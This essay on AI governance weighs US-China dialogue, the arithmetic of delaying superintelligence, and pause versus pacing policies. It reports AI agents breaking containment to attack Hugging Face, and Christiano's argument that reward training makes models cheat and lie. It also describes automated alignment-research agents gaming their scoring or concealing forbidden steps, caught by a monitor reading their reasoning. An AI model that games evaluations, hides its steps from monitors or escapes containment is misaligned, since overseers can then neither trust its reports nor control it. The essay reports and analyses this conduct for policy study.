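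The threat of attack could restrain states that would never admit inspectors, but each state would have to know how advanced its rivals' AI was. AI usually improves in many small steps, so there may be no obvious moment to attack, and a state could move its project underground or spread it over many sites. Iran's case is also discouraging. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Deterrence would fail if a state expected to finish before anyone noticed, or doubted that its rival would dare to attack.

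Confidence-building measures, the least demanding kind of agreement, are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A similar channel for AI could be valuable because an AI malfunction might be mistaken for a deliberate attack. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, a call might convince Chinese leaders that the United States had not ordered the break-in.

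Both countries have reason to sign because such measures require little of them and neither wants an accidental war. Either can leave just as easily. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind (War on the Rocks, 2026).

Specialists in the US and China favour a modest start. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular, narrow talks, modelled partly on an existing agreement between the two militaries on safety at sea. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts and senior officials in the same delegation, because talks in Geneva stalled in 2024.

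Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising subject for talks. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on testing and joint exercises instead. Such talks would not stop anyone from building an unaligned system, but shared tests might help the two governments agree on how dangerous an AI race is.

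### What the United States and China have agreed

In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold formal talks on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September. In its summary of the meeting, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. In its own summary, which War on the Rocks also quotes, China called for continued dialogue, joint efforts to prevent misuse, and human control of AI. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other.

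Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

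VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Without a text, nobody can tell whether it covers every military decision or only major operations, or whether an officer who quickly approves a machine's recommendation counts as involved. The leaders did put other promises in writing in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed in a joint declaration with Russia that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

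None of these arrangements limits the development of AI. Neither country has agreed to train smaller models, delay a release or admit inspectors, and neither would face a penalty for ignoring what it has agreed to. Officials expect Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his preferred abbreviation for AI), which implies that finishing second has little value.

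Bessent also argues that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American developers to stay at the frontier. Stronger models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so staying ahead doesn't protect the United States from systems that its own companies fail to control.

China's stated objections are more about unequal limits on AI development than about how fast it proceeds. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposes unilateral measures that obstruct them. Its latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would conflict with both the initiative and the plan.

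American chip controls make such a slowdown look more likely to Beijing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced restrictions on renting advanced chips abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

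Some employees of leading American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, want their governments to go further. ThePrint reports that they called for a more controlled pace to manage the global risks in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase for his September essay, which included cooperation with China among its three steps, although he rejects a full pause. The employees can't promise anything on behalf of Chinese companies or the American or Chinese government.

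Stronger American law might make an agreement easier. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The United States could hardly promise China that American companies would stay within a training limit when no American law sets one. The White House Accord would not reassure China either, because it is voluntary.

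## Whether slowing development lowers the risk, and what it costs

Governments that refuse to slow AI development usually cite what they would lose. Delay lowers the risk only if people use the extra time to make the eventual system safer.

Suppose a developer could launch a superintelligent system today, with a chance r of catastrophe. Another year of safety work would remove a fraction f of that risk. It would also cost a fraction k of everything at stake, for example because people would die of diseases the system could have cured. The year is worth waiting for if

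r × f > k

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk from unaligned AI starts at 20 percent and each year of delay brings a loss as bad as 1 percentage point of added risk. If each year of delay also removes 25 percent of the remaining risk, the first year cuts the risk by 5 points, to 15 percent. The sixth year still cuts it by about 1.2 points, but the seventh cuts it by only 0.9, so the best delay is six years. If each year removes only 2 percent of the remaining risk, the first year cuts it by 0.4 points and no delay is worthwhile.

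| Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 years | 0.2% | 17.8 points |
| 25% | 6 years | 3.6% | 10.4 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 9.6% | 3.4 points |
| 2% | None | 20% | 0 |

Delay can be worthwhile even when progress is slow. If f is 2 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 50 percent, so someone who thinks the risk starts at 90 percent would wait about 30 years.

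The loss k from each year of delay depends on whose lives count. About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population each year, so 1 percent is a reasonable k for someone who considers only people alive today. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live in the next 100,000 years would lose about 0.001 percent of the total by waiting a year. With k at 0.001 percent, the best delay rises from six years to 30 if f is 25 percent, and is about 300 years if f is 2 percent.

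### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent and carries a δ = 1 percent chance of extinction. He measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. For the average American, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as v is below g/δ, which is 10.

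As people get richer, v rises, and how long they should use the AI depends on how fast it rises. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It then reaches 10 only after 40 years of AI, when consumption is 55 times today's and people have accepted a one-in-three risk of extinction. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster. In one such case v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. People would then use AI for only four and a half years and accept a 4 percent risk. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6 today, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

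Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. It also allows for medical progress that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and a γ of 1 would make every doubling of consumption equally valuable.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
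|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because rich people gain little from becoming richer. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the value of extra years of life doesn't diminish in the same way.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect death rates, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. The 91 percent figure is so high partly because the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed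 number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

These figures compare using AI with never using it, so they don't show whether it would be better to wait. If the limit is 29 percent and the risk is 20 percent, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting a year to reduce the risk to 15 percent may be better still. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and safety research. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code, Houlden found that pausing is the best choice for some parameter values.

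Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, as he notes, and they would accept less risk than his table suggests.

### When to launch, for people alive today

Bostrom does study delay, but he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching raises their life expectancy when

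(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure, like Jones's limits, can't be used to decide whether to launch now or later. When Bostrom adds safety progress to his model, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is low and usually to wait less than ten years if it is higher. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderately slow, as in the table above. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly lowers it, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

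Bostrom's assumptions count heavily against waiting. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and die at a constant rate, which means that 2.5 percent die each year. With k at 2.5 percent, the six-year delay in the first example shrinks to three years. But only about 0.75 percent of people actually die each year, because most people alive today are far from old age. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during the first years of a delay.

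If superintelligence would only extend lives, discounting future years lengthens the best delay, because the distant extra centuries count for less. If it would also make life much better, discounting can shorten the delay, because people want the improvement sooner. People who are reluctant to gamble with their remaining years have reason to wait longer. Giving priority to the worst off supports a shorter delay, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and are often less able to wait. A longer delay would also make sense if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, but Bostrom rejects that view.

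He leaves future generations for later work and does not claim that his results settle what governments should do. For anyone who gives those generations much weight, a year's delay does far less harm than in his model, so the best delay is longer.

### How much time a limit would buy

Estimates of how much a limit would slow AI development come from forecasting models. The table gives projections by members of the AI Futures Project. The first three rows are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last is from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

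| Limit | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to the automation of nearly all office work |
| The same with a 14-day wait | 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week postponement of one company's pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15% on the share of compute used for capabilities research | 1 year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself |

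Postponing a training run delays dangerous capabilities by much less than the postponement itself, because the company's researchers keep working. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and his other estimates are the middle of a wide range. In the delay model, with a 20 percent risk and f at 25 percent, a year's delay removes 5 percentage points of risk, two months removes 0.9, and three days removes less than 0.05.

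Under the cap, developers would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute, raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent, and spends more on safety.

A rough calculation suggests that even a severe cap on compute for capabilities research might gain only about a year. If a company's total compute grows fourfold every year, cutting the share for this research from 64 to 15 percent returns it to the amount it had about a year earlier, and that amount then starts growing again. A waiting period before deployment has less effect at first but continues to slow each new generation, so elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine the two.

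### Unilateral pauses, joint pauses and pacing

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops improving its most capable models while others continue. In a joint pause, all the leading developers stop. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A strong objection to one of these policies may be much weaker when applied to another.

| Objection | Unilateral pause | Joint pause | Pacing |
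|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developers carry on | Strong | Weak if verification works | Depends on the length of the lead |
| Alignment research needs strong models | Moderate | Strong if the pause comes early | Weak |
| Chips and ideas build up | Weak | Strong if the pause ends suddenly | Moderate |
| People lose the benefits of AI | Weak, since others still supply them | Strong if the pause is long | Moderate |
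| Enforcement concentrates power | Weak if voluntary | Strong | Moderate |

**Careless developers.** An essay from the GPT-3 era on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave readers a choice between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The dates were made up, but the answer depends on how risky each developer's system would be, how quickly research lowers that risk, and how much later the careless developer would finish. Suppose the careful developer's system would carry a 10 percent risk today and the careless developer's a 40 percent risk, and research removes a quarter of either risk each year. If the careful developer withdraws and the careless one finishes four years later, the risk is 12.7 percent, higher than if the careful developer had gone ahead now. If the careless one finishes five years later, the risk is 9.5 percent, so the withdrawal helps slightly.

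A voluntary joint pause could fail if a company cheats. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that scientists agreed on precautions for DNA research in 1975, but commercial rivals rarely hold back. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

A pause by a whole country would also deprive foreign developers of models to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Chinese developers learn from the answers American models give, and from ideas Americans have published and methods they have shown to work, so a slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American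 developers' compute or their use of automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the research, that compute can increasingly replace human researchers. He considers the objections that China might pool its chips while American companies could not, and that export controls might fail. His argument and ChinaTalk's make a good case that the United States can afford to slow down for a while. They support a unilateral pause of many years much less strongly, because China could use that time to build more chips and develop its own methods.

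Alignment researchers may learn little about a dangerous system until they have something close to it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown. In most of his scenarios, the best strategy is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

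The timing of a pause could matter a great deal. If a year of work removes 10 percent of the risk before such a system exists and 50 percent afterwards, a year's pause cuts a 20 percent risk by 2 percentage points if it comes before the system and by 10 if it comes after. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause again when it would help.

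A late pause is safe only if developers can contain the system while they study it. Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company close to a valuable breakthrough would also lose the most by stopping, and its weights would be especially valuable to rivals or spies. Pacing development avoids some of these problems because the models researchers study get stronger in smaller steps.

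During a pause in training, people may keep making chips and finding better training methods. Suppose that each year the supply of chips doubles and training becomes three times as efficient, so the effective computing power available for training grows sixfold. After a two-year pause, developers could make a 36-fold jump at once, without the intermediate generation of models from which they would have learned what goes wrong. Bostrom warns that this could make development after a pause more dangerous than steady progress.

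The jump would probably be smaller in practice. Companies would have less reason to buy training chips during a pause, and researchers could not test their ideas at full scale. If capacity only doubled each year, the jump after two years would be fourfold, which is less than one ordinary year's progress in this example. Governments could also end the pause in steps, by letting each new training run exceed the last by only a set amount. The hardwired pause would go further and shrink the stock of chips that can train frontier models.

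Better training methods are harder to restrict than chips, and Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can build dangerous systems on consumer hardware. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after ten years a single H100 chip could complete in about 49 days a run that needs 10^26 operations today. If training became only 1.4 times as efficient every year, the same chip would need about 270 years. A long pause therefore depends on slowing research into training methods, or on using the time well enough that nobody needs to extend it.

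A unilateral pause causes little build-up of unused chips and ideas, because other developers keep using new ones as they arrive. A compute cap can cause some build-up. If the cap ended suddenly, Larsen and Dean's example company could more than triple the compute it uses for capabilities research by taking chips away from its customers.

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, most obviously in medicine. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a joint pause of that length would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. People could still use existing models during a pause, but these might not prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom doubts that systems short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long trials and then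 take time to reach patients.

Medical progress without AGI would lower the risk of dying while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait carries today. A policy that restricts general-purpose frontier models but leaves medical AI alone would make such treatments more likely.

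Enforcing a pause could concentrate power. Bostrom worries that a system of control strong enough to enforce one would make the future more totalitarian. An exemption for national security could also move AI development from companies into armies, with less public oversight. A temporary pause might become permanent because the officials who run it never find a good moment to end it.

These dangers are greatest for a long joint pause, which needs the most enforcement. But racing can concentrate power too, since a company or state that controlled the first superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. Pacing needs less enforcement than a global halt, although auditors would still have to see how companies use their compute. Expiry dates and independent courts would limit abuse but make it easier for a government to end a pause before the danger had passed.

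### Why people who fear the same systems disagree

AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack convinced Amodei that AI companies should slow down. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one in that attack could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

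Amodei expects an extra year or two of alignment work to help a great deal, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because of authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Competition from authoritarian states is a strong reason against a unilateral pause, but not against a joint one that those states also kept. His case against a verified joint pause therefore rests on the lost benefits, his confidence in alignment and his doubts that such a pause is feasible.

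That last doubt has some support, since Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". But the plan called for talks with China while keeping chip controls, so Xi's reaction doesn't show how China would respond to a pause that bound both countries equally.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

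Much of this disagreement is about f, the fraction of the remaining risk that alignment work removes each year. If f is 75 percent, a 20 percent risk falls to 1 percent in a little over two years. If f is 25 percent, the same drop takes more than ten years. Nobody has measured f, and neither Amodei nor Lifland can derive it from past research, because no one has yet aligned a superintelligent system.

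Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI estimate a much higher risk. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom answers that everyone alive will also die if nobody builds it. But in his own model, never launching is the best choice if disaster is almost certain and research can't reduce the risk, so their dispute depends heavily on how likely disaster is. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

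Other critics think the risk is overstated or too uncertain to justify a slowdown. In 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that the open letter calling for a six-month pause ignored present misuse in favour of hypothetical threats, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. The incidents of 2026 weaken the claim that loss of control is only hypothetical, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. With f at 25 percent and k at 1 percent, someone who puts the risk below 4 percent has no reason to wait even a year.

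Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They accept that AI research is rapidly becoming automated, but they are less sure how much this will speed up AI or endanger people, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing development outweigh its drawbacks. They would prepare now by giving the government more information about automated research, developing verification and setting danger thresholds. If a threshold were crossed, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety and wider use of existing AI. Most of this preparation would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, and without it a government might be unable to slow development if it later decided to.

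## Which policies each approach puts first

People who disagree about f, the share of the remaining risk that a year of alignment work removes, tend to rank policies differently. Those who expect alignment research to succeed soon want governments to fund it and otherwise interfere little, while those who expect it to take decades want to halt advanced AI development first. Few advocates publish a numbered list, so this table orders each approach's policies by what its advocates say must happen first.

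| Position | First | Second | Third | Belief behind the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment, with light rules | Money, computing power and model access for researchers | Government testing institutes and legal protection for testers | A duty on developers to adopt methods that work | Alignment is solvable in the time available |
| Slow development to give alignment research time | Better security and limits on the pace of development | Agreements that bind rivals | More alignment research in the time gained | Alignment is solvable, but not at the present speed |
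| Prohibit until someone demonstrates alignment | An international halt | Chip controls and inspections to enforce it | Alignment research, under restrictions | Nobody is close to a solution, and one failure could be final |
| Doubt that either is urgent | Rules against harm that AI already does | Limits on the power of large AI companies | Ordinary product testing | A takeover by AI is unlikely or remote |

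### Solving alignment with light rules

Amodei was once close to the first position, since he hoped that careful work and his "Race to the Top" would make the risk very small. In September 2026, however, he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei relies more on assertion than argument when he says careful work will be enough for much stronger ones.

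The policies specific to this view cost little compared with a halt. Companies already pay for research that helps them sell a model, so public money does the most good when it funds research with no commercial use. In 2025, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers.

Researchers also need computing power and access to models. Governments can supply computing time, as the United States does on a small scale through its National AI Research Resource. But outsiders can read a closed model's internal activity, retrain it or compare copies saved during training only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to give them access.

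Developers' terms of service often forbid the attacks that a thorough test requires. Testers who break the terms can lose their account or face a claim under anti-hacking law. Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A statute could make that promise binding, but it would need to define good faith narrowly enough to exclude criminals who claim to be researchers.

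A government institute can see secrets that a company would not show a university. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation through a bill that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. He also sees signs of broad support in Congress for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

None of this lowers the risk from a developer that ignores the results. In the invented example of five independent projects, halving u in all five cut the total risk from 41 to 23 percent. If only two projects adopt a new method, the total risk is still 27 percent even if the method makes both perfectly safe. Requiring all developers to adopt a moderately good method can therefore reduce risk more than discovering an excellent one that only some adopt. But someone must certify that the required method works, and no accepted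 test of alignment exists.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

The case for relying on alignment research is stronger if that research can speed up. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. They gave AI agents one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

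In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method in writing before seeing any result. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the outcome and posted it where all five agents could see it. The rules forbade the agents from copying good behaviour from a stronger model or training on benchmark data.

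The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s₀ is the untrained model's result, s is the trained model's and 1 is perfect. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such shares, which punishes uneven improvement. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps would score 43 percent, although the ordinary average is 63. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's results on three tests of general ability.

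Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they improved almost every result.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at roughly $4 an hour each would cost about $130 over that time, not counting the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

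Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers had one attempt and no results to learn from, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with an average of 20 percent for the human proposals, but Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20 percent.

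Another test was closer to commercial development. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early copy of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least for faults that a benchmark can detect.

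The study provides much less evidence about faults that nobody can yet measure, some of which may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The agents also relied heavily on known ideas, and 98 percent of their methods against sycophancy used one published technique. The paper limits its claim to well-characterised alignment failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that limit.

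Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 2.4 percent of 1,601 transcripts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, built training data to imitate a benchmark, or concealed a forbidden step. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, though future models might not.

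Whether automation favours the alignment-first position depends on which kinds of research it speeds up. Consider a case in the delay model with a 20 percent risk, an f of 25 percent and dangerous systems that are six years of ordinary research away. If AI triples the speed of both capabilities and alignment research, the systems arrive in two years, but researchers will have done six years' worth of alignment work by then and reduced the risk to 3.6 percent. If AI triples the speed of capabilities research alone, they will have done only two years' worth, and the risk will be 11 percent. Zvi's *AI #194* mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Alignment problems are probably hardest to automate when there is no reliable way to score the answers, because a wrong answer can pass unnoticed.

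### Slowing development

Christiano doubts that research will be ready in time at the current pace. In the Hinton Lectures, three public talks he gave in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He thinks that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make the odds of a takeover roughly even, and he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

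He argues that developers train models by rewarding high scores, which produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. He calls the available fixes promising but partial, because punishing a model can teach it to cheat more cleverly.

The third lecture covered remedies, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down further when it matters most. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his advice as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. Security comes early because a less careful rival could steal a very powerful model that a developer had built but was holding back, and the developer could then no longer safely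 wait.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, puts an international agreement first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime between the United States and China as central to the plan. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research and make AI research fully transparent, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040. Rodriguez and Cox call the period before then "a cautious decade spent solving alignment". Even with this slower development, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

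Full transparency would help outsiders check safety work, but it could also spread the more efficient training methods that make such an agreement harder to enforce.

### Prohibition first

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research. In 2023 it adopted a new strategy with policy, communications and research as its three objectives. MIRI (2024) described the policy objective as an international halt on progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. MIRI still does some alignment research, but much less than before, and it has become more doubtful that this research will succeed in time if policy fails.

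MIRI's later draft agreement starts with a halt and relies on alignment research to make ending it possible. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, so people who think the alignment problem can be solved, but not soon, can support MIRI's plan and oppose the Sanders-Casar bill.

### Doubts about both

People who think neither approach is urgent may still want strict rules. In their reply to the 2023 letter, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a colleague asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Such laws would do little to stop an unaligned system beyond giving outsiders more information about how companies build AI.

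Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, supports a pause and strict regulation, but he would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. In an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he put the chance of doom at 5 to 10 percent, which he considers more than high enough to take seriously. But he worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling very powerful AI and leaving the public helpless.

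If the creators of an AI system are the main danger, a system that serves them faithfully makes the problem worse. This is a good reason to pair alignment research with limits on how companies may use the results, but a weaker reason to stop the research while companies continue to build, because an unaligned system could harm the public as well as its creators. Casper still spends about half his time on technical safeguards, mainly ones that keep working after someone retrains an open model.

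### What changes the order

An extension of the delay model shows how the choice between funding alignment research and slowing development depends on facts such as whether rivals slow down too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous system built today would carry a 40 percent risk. A government can double the alignment work done each year, slow development by three years, or do both. If rivals ignore the slowdown, it delays the dangerous system by only six months.

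| f | Years until dangerous systems | No policy | Research doubled | Slowdown, all comply | Slowdown, rivals ignore it | Research doubled and all slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 9% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1 | 30% | 23% | 13% | 26% | 4% |
| 5% | 5 | 31% | 24% | 27% | 30% | 18% |
| 5% | 1 | 38% | 36% | 33% | 37% | 27% |

If dangerous systems are five years away, doubling research adds five years' worth of work and the slowdown adds three, so research comes first. If they are one year away, doubling research adds only one year's worth, so the slowdown comes first, provided rivals comply. If rivals don't comply, research comes first in every row. In practice, funding would also take effect slowly because new researchers need training, which strengthens the case for a slowdown when time is short.

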